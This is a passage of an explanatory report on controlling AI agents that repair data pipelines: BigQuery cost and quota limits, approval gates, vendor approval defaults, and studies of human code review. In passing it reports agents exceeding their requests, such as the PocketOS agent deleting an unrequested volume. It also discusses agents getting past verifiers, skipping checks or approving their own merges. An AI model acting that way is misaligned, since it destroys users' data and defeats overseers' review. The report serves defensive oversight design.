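The cap should count rows that differ after the script runs, because a correct script may delete and rebuild a whole table, as the repaired payment script did. A normal nightly run adds about 1,000 rows to `daily_revenue` and corrects a few older ones. A cap of 1,500 rows would allow that update but block a repair that wiped out the table's history.

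### Fifty scans of a 4 TiB table

Suppose the marketplace also keeps a 4 TiB table of website visits on BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. A job that reads it breaks overnight, and an agent tries 50 repairs, scanning the full table each time. Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing* offers a choice between paying for the data each query processes and paying for computing capacity over time. With the first option, at $6.25 per TiB and ignoring the free first TiB each month, the most the agent can spend on scans is:

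| Limits | Data scanned | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 × 4 TiB = 200 TiB | $1,250 |
| Five attempts | 5 × 4 TiB = 20 TiB | $125 |
| 20 GiB per attempt | 50 × 20 GiB = 1,000 GiB | $6.10 |
| Both | 5 × 20 GiB = 100 GiB | $0.61 |

The last two rows assume one query per attempt and require the agent to work on part of the table, such as a single day's visits. The finished repair may still need one full run, which costs $25. A sensible policy would therefore cap exploratory queries at 20 GiB and let the agent request one larger run when its repair is ready.

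An agent can easily cause a full scan by accident if it selects every column with `LIMIT 10` to see what a table looks like. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* warns that on a table without clustering (storage that groups similar rows), BigQuery still reads and bills for the entire table. On the visits table, those ten rows would cost $25. BigQuery's preview function returns sample rows for free, so an agent's tools should include it.

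### Which limits stop work

Those 50 scans may do more harm by exhausting the project's quota than by costing $1,250. By default, a BigQuery project billed by data processed can process 200 TiB a day, exactly what the agent used. According to Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas*, once a project reaches its quota, BigQuery stops working for everyone in it until midnight Pacific time, normally 8 a.m. in London. If the agent used up the quota at 4 a.m. London time, the marketplace's 6 a.m. mailing job could not query its invoices.

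An administrator can also set a daily quota per user, which is unlimited by default. The quota is the same for every person and service account, so the agent can't be given a lower one. Giving the agent its own project with a small quota solves this and keeps it from using up anyone else's allowance. A quota of 2 TiB a day, for example, would limit the agent's spending on scans to $12.50 a day. This works only if the agent has no credentials for another project, because Google Cloud notes that a user who has reached one project's quota can run the query from another.

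| Control | Effect | When it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BigQuery maximum bytes billed | Rejects the query without charge | Before the query runs, from an estimate |
| BigQuery daily quota | Rejects further queries | Before a query that would exceed it |
| BigQuery maximum slots | Caps the computing capacity in use | While queries run |
| Google Cloud budget | Sends an email | After spending reaches a set level |
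| Neon live-branch limit, as tested | Rejects the new branch | At the request |
| Neon usage figures, as tested | Inform the user only | First after 15 minutes, then hourly |

The daily quota and the cap on bytes are for customers who pay by data processed. Customers who pay for capacity set a maximum number of slots, BigQuery's unit of computing power. A runaway query then can't raise the bill above the cost of those slots, but it can slow every other job that shares them. Google Cloud suggests separate pools of slots for separate workloads, and an agent is a good candidate for its own pool. Snowflake's credits also pay for computing time, so its customers have the same reason to keep an agent off the machines that run the nightly pipeline.

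Late metering weakens any limit that relies on it. Ang and colleagues found that Neon's usage figures first appeared 15 minutes into an experiment and then changed only on the hour. If a company's script relied on similarly delayed figures to switch an agent off at $100, an agent scanning 4 TiB a minute could finish all 50 scans before the first scan appeared in the figures. An estimate made before each query avoids the delay but can be too cautious. For clustered tables, BigQuery estimates the most a query could read, so it may reject a query that would have stayed under the cap.

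The software between the agent and the platform can also fail to apply a limit. BigQuery accepts a maximum for any query, but according to the manual for CData's Python connector, the connector's setting for this maximum has no effect on standard queries. An engineer could enter a cap there, see no error and have no protection. Running one deliberately oversized query would reveal the problem.

### Cheap changes that do great damage

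Consumption limits work well against waste. Tomitsuka and colleagues found that 57% of Muse Spark 1.3's warehouse spending went to tasks on which it scored below 5 out of 100, so that model's long, expensive runs often failed.

How much an agent consumes is a poor guide to how much harm it does. No plausible cap on tokens, time or money would have stopped the PocketOS agent's single deletion request.

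A change to a single row can be worse than a mass deletion because nobody notices it. Suppose the marketplace's billing job reads the commission rate from a settings table, and an agent changes 10% to 1% while tidying up number formats. On a day with revenue of £95,000, the marketplace charges £950 instead of £9,500. The change affects one row and costs almost nothing to run. It also doesn't alter `daily_revenue`, so a verifier that checks only that table will pass the change. The settings table needs its own permission or approval rule.

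A decision that costs little to produce can also be harmful. In one Argo-Bench task, agents had to decide where to cut $9.6 million from a budget for courier bonuses. GPT-6 Astra, whose runs cost an average of $2.71 in model fees, produced a plan that would have lost $86,281. Cutting every bonus by the same proportion would have saved about $400,000.

### When the limit stops a job halfway

A hard limit can cause the kind of damage it is meant to prevent. If the nightly run writes `daily_revenue` and then reaches its quota, BigQuery rejects the query that would have updated `charges`, leaving the two tables inconsistent. A transactional run keeps the inconsistency out of production.

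A branch doesn't make unfinished work useful. Neon completed 348 of the 1,000 simulated trials, but Ang and colleagues counted the whole workload as failed because its last step combines the results of all of them. Checking the remaining allowance before a long job starts wastes fewer resources than stopping the job a third of the way through.

Cleaning up also uses resources. An agent that has used up its allowance can't delete its temporary tables or close its branches, and abandoned branches count towards a limit like Neon's. In Gou and colleagues' system, they can also take up storage, because the system keeps old data for as long as a named snapshot refers to it. The platform should therefore do the cleanup under a separate allowance, after an engineer has had time to inspect the failed work.

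### When limits are too low

A tight limit could lead an agent to make a superficial fix. To repair the renamed column, the agent must read `order_total`. To check whether the new column includes tax, it must also recompute a day the company has already billed. If the limit allows only one of these, an agent told to get the job running will probably skip the check.

No published experiment appears to test this on pipelines, but some results are consistent with it. Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17.0 points on Argo-Bench when its reasoning effort rose from low to medium, 5.9 from medium to high, and 4.0 from high to extra-high. DataClawEval also found that models using more tokens didn't tend to score higher, but the Argo-Bench result is better evidence because it compares one model at different effort levels. However, it concerns how much the model reasons, not how many queries it may run.

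In one Argo-Bench task, an extra check led GPT-6.1 Sol to correct its mistake. Agents had to work out which customers were members when a discount offer went out. Twenty-four of the failing runs relied on the dates in the membership contracts, which were misleading because members whose cards were declined lost their benefits weeks before the contract ended. GPT-6.1 Sol began with the same dates, but it then compared them with the orders, found 1,057 that should have received a member benefit but hadn't, and started again. It was one of only three models to publish the right table. A limit set to the cost of its first attempt would have left it with the wrong table.

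Teams can reduce this risk by giving checks a separate allowance that the agent can't use for more repair attempts. When the agent reaches either limit, it should hand its findings to an engineer and leave the job stopped. Teams can use shadow runs to set the limit. If most successful repairs of one kind scan less than 50 GiB, a cap of 200 GiB leaves room for an unusual case and still stops the agent long before it has scanned 4 TiB fifty times.

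## Product documents and studies of reviewers: approval gates for critical changes

An engineer who takes over from a stopped agent has to decide whether to publish its repair. An approval gate requires that decision for certain changes, however confident the agent is. The gate works only if the agent cannot bypass it and the engineer has enough time and information to notice a mistake.

### Where a gate can sit

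When the column `amount` becomes `order_total`, the agent could ask for approval at several stages of the repair.

The earliest approval gate is the *plan*. Google Cloud recommends asking its Data Engineering Agent for one before complex work. The plan covers the agent's assumptions, the files it will modify and any data cleaning it intends to do. An engineer who reads "`order_total` means the same as `amount`" may remember that the new column includes tax, and correcting the plan takes almost no effort. However, the plan can't include assumptions that the agent hasn't identified.

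A reviewer of the finished *code* sees exactly what will run. For this repair, the difference is one changed word, and it looks right.

At the merge, the reviewer can inspect the tables on the branch as well as the code. This takes longer, but the merge is the first point at which wrong amounts are visible.

A gate can also hold a single command, such as one that deletes a table, until an engineer approves it. An approval prompt might have saved PocketOS's database. But these prompts show the engineer little context, and the command that emptied the Supabase site in July 2026 didn't look destructive.

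Approving code has longer-lasting consequences than approving data. Once the engineer accepts the new query, the job uses it every night, and each transactional run publishes its results without further approval. If the query joins `orders` to `refunds` too early, the table may be correct on Tuesday because no order that day had two refunds, but wrong on Wednesday because one did.

### Which changes are critical

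A change is critical if the team can't easily undo it, if it affects something important downstream, or if it involves sensitive data.

Whether the team can undo a change depends partly on the time. The marketplace can restore `daily_revenue` at any hour, but the mailing job sends the invoices at 06:00, so the team has three hours to notice a mistake after a merge at 03:00 and five minutes after a merge at 05:55.

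A program can trace the blast radius by following the platform's lineage records downstream. From `refunds` it would reach `daily_revenue`, then the dashboard and `charges`, then `invoices` and the mailing job. Databricks' *Introducing Genie ZeroOps* describes the company's lineage as the complete dependency graph of every asset. But even a very good catalogue is unlikely to include a spreadsheet exported by finance.

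Sensitive data includes personal details, permissions and prices, such as the commission rate in the settings table.

For the marketplace, the rules might look like this:

| Change | Can the team undo it? | What it affects | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run a repaired job on a data branch | Yes | Nothing in production | Automatic |
| Rerun a crashed job with the same code, within the retry cap | Yes | The usual tables | Automatic |
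| Add a missing column description | Yes | Documentation | Automatic |
| Repair a stock report that no other job reads | Yes | One team | Automatic above a confidence threshold, with audits |
| Read `order_total` instead of `amount` | Until the invoices go out | Dashboard and bills | Reviewed |
| Recalculate last month's `daily_revenue` | The table, but not payments based on it | Past bills | Reviewed |
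| Change the commission rate | Until the invoices go out | Every bill | Reviewed by finance |
| Copy customers' postcodes into a table that sellers can read | Not once a seller has read it | Customers' privacy | Reviewed by whoever is responsible for personal data |
| Delete `orders` or its old snapshots | Not after the files are gone | Everything downstream | Forbidden |
| Change the verifier, a retention period or the agent's own permissions | Perhaps, but too late for changes made meanwhile | All later changes | Forbidden |

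"Forbidden" applies only to the agent, so an engineer can still delete old snapshots from an account the agent can't use. Any change not on the list should go to a reviewer. The program that applies the rules should check the differences between the branch and production.

### What the products do by default

Databricks' agent, Genie Code, writes and runs pipelines. In March 2026, it asked for approval before running code, according to Microsoft, which offers Databricks on Azure. On 4 June, release notes from Microsoft (2026) announced an auto-approve mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action and blocks risky ones. By November, auto-approve was the default for new users, according to Databricks' *Navigate Genie Code*.

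Databricks calls auto-approve in Genie Code "a productivity feature, not a security boundary" and advises customers to keep it off when they work with production data. Yet the approval prompt labels this mode "Recommended". A company that connects Genie Code to production without changing the settings goes against Databricks' advice.

The classifier compares each action with the user's request. It lets the agent run read-only queries, write to tables the user owns, and run pipelines the user has mentioned. It also allows destructive actions that the user explicitly asks for, such as dropping a named table. It is meant to block actions that go beyond the request, such as dropping a table the user never mentioned, changing permissions, deploying to production, or sending data to a third party. When it blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which may then try a narrower action.

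These rules address agents that go beyond a request, as when the PocketOS agent deleted a volume nobody had asked it to touch. They do much less about mistakes in the requested work. For example, if the owner of `daily_revenue` asks for a repair and the agent mistakenly includes tax in the figures, it is still acting within the request.

Databricks' pages don't all describe the same behaviour. *Use Genie Code for pipeline development*, also from November, says the agent asks before it runs code or updates a pipeline, but it does so only if the user has changed the default. A team should check the setting rather than rely on the documentation.

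Genie Code can also run as a step in a scheduled job. Auto-approval is always on in these jobs, so nobody can review an action before it happens, according to Databricks' *Genie Code task for jobs*. The task has the same tools and data sources as the user would have in a chat. One suggested use is to investigate a ticket and propose a fix, which is quite safe if the account can only read production but much less safe if it can write there.

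Users can change the approval mode themselves. Administrators can turn off "partner-powered AI features" for a whole workspace, which removes the agent's ability to act and leaves an assistant that can only answer, according to Databricks' *Genie Code*. On 29 June 2026, Databricks removed the switch that let users choose between chat and agent modes. Users who want only an explanation now have to say so in the prompt, and the Replit incident shows that such an instruction guarantees little. Two related products, Genie One and Genie Agents, can run only read-only queries, according to Databricks.

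Databricks has announced a more cautious agent, Genie ZeroOps, for repairing production pipelines. It tests each fix in an isolated environment on a clone of the production data. Pulse 2.0's *Databricks Introduces Genie ZeroOps For Data And AI Operations* reports that the product was entering private preview, that users can choose which actions it may take, and that it applies nothing to production without a user's approval.

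Google's Data Engineering Agent has a firmer gate. As of December 2026, it still could not execute pipelines, so a person had to run or schedule them. Approval of its plans is optional, and Google suggests wording for approving a plan before seeing it. The risk is limited because the agent can't run the result. But the plan may include cleaning steps such as filling in missing values, and an engineer who doesn't read it could miss a line that sets missing amounts to zero.

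In May 2026, Snowflake's desktop coding agent, Cortex Code, had two main modes, one that asks for confirmation and one that bypasses approvals. Snowflake's *Permission modes* recommends the first for overnight tasks, because a task that stalls at a prompt is safer than a runaway agent. To avoid stalls, the user can run a new task once and approve the tools it needs, so that later runs don't ask. If one of those tools can run any SQL statement, the approval may cover far more than the user saw in the first run. A few tools, including one that runs code in a web page, always ask, regardless of the administrator's policy.

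| Product | Documentation from | Does without asking, by default | Waits for a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genie Code in a chat | November 2026 | Whatever the classifier allows | Nothing, unless the user changes the mode |
| Genie Code in a scheduled job | November 2026 | Whatever the classifier allows | Nothing |
| Genie ZeroOps | Private preview | Diagnoses faults and tests fixes on a clone | Any change to production |
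| Google's Data Engineering Agent | December 2026 | Reads sample data and writes pipeline code | Running or scheduling the pipeline |
| Cortex Code | May 2026 | Uses tools the user has already approved | Tools the user hasn't approved |

It is harder to find out how much access companies actually give their agents. Tagliabue and colleagues write that most enterprises don't trust agents enough to let them work on production data, but they cite no survey.

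### Prompts, permissions and self-approval

Genie Code acts with its user's permissions, so if an engineer may overwrite `daily_revenue`, the platform will accept the same command from the agent. The only obstacle is an approval prompt in the agent's own software, which might not appear. Once an engineer chooses "Always allow" for a tool, the prompt no longer appears for that tool in any later chat, even if the engineer switches to "Ask first".

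Anthropic ran into a similar problem with Claude Code, which can also replace approval prompts with a classifier. Actions that match a user's standing permissions never reach the classifier, so Claude Code drops any permissions that would let the agent run arbitrary code when it enters this mode. One blocked action is retrying a failed deployment with a flag that skips the checks. An agent could get past a verifier in the same way.

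A gate enforced by permissions doesn't rely on the agent's software. If the agent's key doesn't allow merges into `main`, the platform rejects any merge the agent attempts. Sheng and colleagues describe the merge as a natural boundary for human review, but it is one only if permissions enforce it. Their sample script runs a pipeline on a branch, checks the result and merges it into `main` without involving anyone. That's reasonable for routine work, but an agent whose key allows merges could run the same script on a billing table.

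An agent shouldn't approve its own merge, because whatever led it to write a wrong repair will probably lead it to accept the repair too. If it wrongly assumes that `order_total` excludes tax, it will find nothing wrong with the revenue figures the repair produces. A second agent built on the same model is a weak check, since it can make the same mistake and follow the same instruction planted in the data.

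Companies can lose the separation between author and approver without noticing. An agent that uses an engineer's login can approve its own work under the engineer's name, and the log will record a human approval. An agent may also keep editing a branch after someone has approved it. Approval should therefore apply to one commit, and any later change to the branch should cancel it.

### How closely people review

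Doolpa's *Anthropic Launches Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026), a second-hand report, says developers approved 93% of permission requests. That figure alone can't show that developers were fatigued, though it is often taken as a sign that they were. At that rate, developers would refuse 70 of every 1,000 requests, and if 10 of the 1,000 were harmful, the refusals could include all 10 or none.

The best long-term evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, and by the end of the study it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, based on its own labels.

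The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying those percentages to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of where the extra work went:

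| Review by a person | For every 100 pull requests before | For the 310 that replaced them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but nine times as many went through with no human review. The share of pull requests covered by automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and that the labels may favour safer changes. They studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic.

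Open-source projects show a similar pattern, although AI authorship may not be the cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, an October 2026 paper, examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests. The median gap between these and pull requests with signs of AI use was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", the contributors with the heaviest automation, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so some of them were already working with little review.

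*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review. Those from developers who didn't own the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. In a data pipeline, changes from non-owners would need more scrutiny, because non-owners are less likely to know, for example, that `order_total` includes tax.

In a survey with 239 valid responses, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that 77.8% had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with interviews of 24 developers who review a lot of code, links the volume of pull requests to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

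These figures measure how much people review and how they feel about it, but not the share of wrong changes that reviewers stop. The threshold formula requires that share, which was assumed to be 80% in the earlier example. A company can estimate its own rate by submitting repairs it knows are wrong, such as the faulty join, on branches that the platform will refuse to merge. If reviewers reject only four out of ten, the gate is much weaker than assumed, although ten trials leave a wide margin of error.

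### When the code looks right and the table is wrong

Data teams probably face the same pressure on reviewers' time, but the reassuring figures on reversed changes may not apply to them. An application bug often causes a complaint or a crash that leads someone to reverse the change, while a silent error in a revenue table may never cause either.

Reviewers of pipelines also need to see a comparison of the data, because the one-word change to `order_total` does not reveal the tax.

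The obvious comparison, between the branch and production, doesn't help much with a new day's revenue, because production has no rows for that day yet. Every row appears as an addition. Rerunning a day that the marketplace has already billed is more useful, because the platform can then show the reviewer which rows changed:

| Repair | Rows unchanged | Rows changed | Typical change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
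| Correct | 1,000 | 0 | None |
| Faulty join | 960 | 40 | £80 becomes £180 |
| Tax included | 0 | 1,000 | Up by 20% |

A reviewer could read this in under a minute. An increase of exactly 20% across all sellers would strongly suggest tax, and the reviewer could trace the 40 changed rows to orders with two refunds. This example assumes that only those 40 sellers had refunds that day. In ordinary data, late refunds also legitimately change old rows. Running both versions of the code on the same snapshot of the source tables removes most of that noise.

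Comparing versions of a table can't help if there is no earlier version or if the earlier figures were also wrong. In those cases, someone who knows the business has to check a few rows by hand.

### Two hundred proposals a day

Suppose the marketplace's agents propose 200 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 33 hours a day. If an engineer can review carefully for four hours a day, the company needs nine engineers who do little else. One engineer reviewing all 200 in seven hours could spend about two minutes on each.

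Sheng and colleagues expect verification to become the bottleneck soon, because agents can explore faster than people can check the results. They don't measure review time, but if 1% of 300,000 new branches a week each needed a ten-minute review, people would spend 500 hours a week reviewing. Most branches never need a review, since many hold failed attempts or ordinary runs.

*Tiers* save the most time. If the rules let 140 of the 200 changes through automatically and engineers audit one in ten of those, 74 reviews remain. The saving depends on the rules sorting changes correctly. The 60 changes that still need approval will also be the harder ones, so ten minutes may no longer be enough for each.

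*Batching* helps when one cause leads to many proposals, as with the 50 reports that use the renamed column. The platform should remove any report from the batch if its data changed differently from the others. Batching unrelated changes saves time only because nobody looks at each one.

| Approach | Daily reviews | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review everything | 200 × 10 minutes | 33.3 |
| Tiers, with audits | (60 + 14) × 10 minutes | 12.3 |
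| Tiers and batching, if the 60 changes have 20 causes | 20 × 15 minutes + 14 × 10 minutes | 7.3 |

*Data comparisons* could shorten each review, but their larger benefit is that a short review can find the error.

*AI reviewers* are the remedy that He and colleagues' company relied on most. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* reports that developers in its survey said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up than those who did not. The teams with the heaviest review load may be the most likely to adopt it, which would hide a real benefit. Some companies have gone further, and the same paper quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". For a billing table, that would leave only the automatic checks, and the sample verifier for `daily_revenue`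 accepted the repair that included tax.

Querying unmerged branches lets people use data before anyone has reviewed it. *Querying Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Tagliabue, 2026) demonstrates a system that runs a query on every open version of a table and reports where the results agree. The approach comes from supervaluationism, a theory in logic that treats a statement as true if it is true however one settles the open questions.

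For example, two agents have repaired the nightly job on separate branches. One calculates Tuesday's revenue as £95,000 and the other as £115,000. A manager's questions would get these answers:

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| What was Tuesday's revenue? | £95,000 on one branch, £115,000 on the other |
| Was it above £90,000? | True |
| Was it above £100,000? | Mixed |

A third type of question asks for a list, such as the sellers with the most revenue, and the system shows how the branches' lists differ. The system has to evaluate the whole question on each branch, because it can't get the answer by combining verdicts on the question's parts. For example, "above £100,000" and "at most £100,000" both get a mixed verdict, meaning true on some branches and false on others, but "one or the other" is true on every branch.

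Querying each branch separately is slow when there are many, so Tagliabue modified a query engine to share the work. With 50 branches, the modified engine ran a complicated join 12 times as fast as separate queries, but a simple count only half as fast. A true-or-false question took about 11 milliseconds regardless of the number of branches, because the engine stops as soon as it finds two that disagree, though it has to check every branch if they all agree.

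The demonstration uses sales forecasts, where several answers can be reasonable, but when two repairs of the same revenue table differ, at least one is wrong. A manager who only wants to know whether Tuesday was a normal day doesn't need the review, but the billing job needs one figure for each seller, so someone still has to choose between the repairs. The repairs can also agree and both be wrong. If both agents had made the tax mistake, both branches would show £115,000, and the system would answer that revenue was definitely above £100,000.
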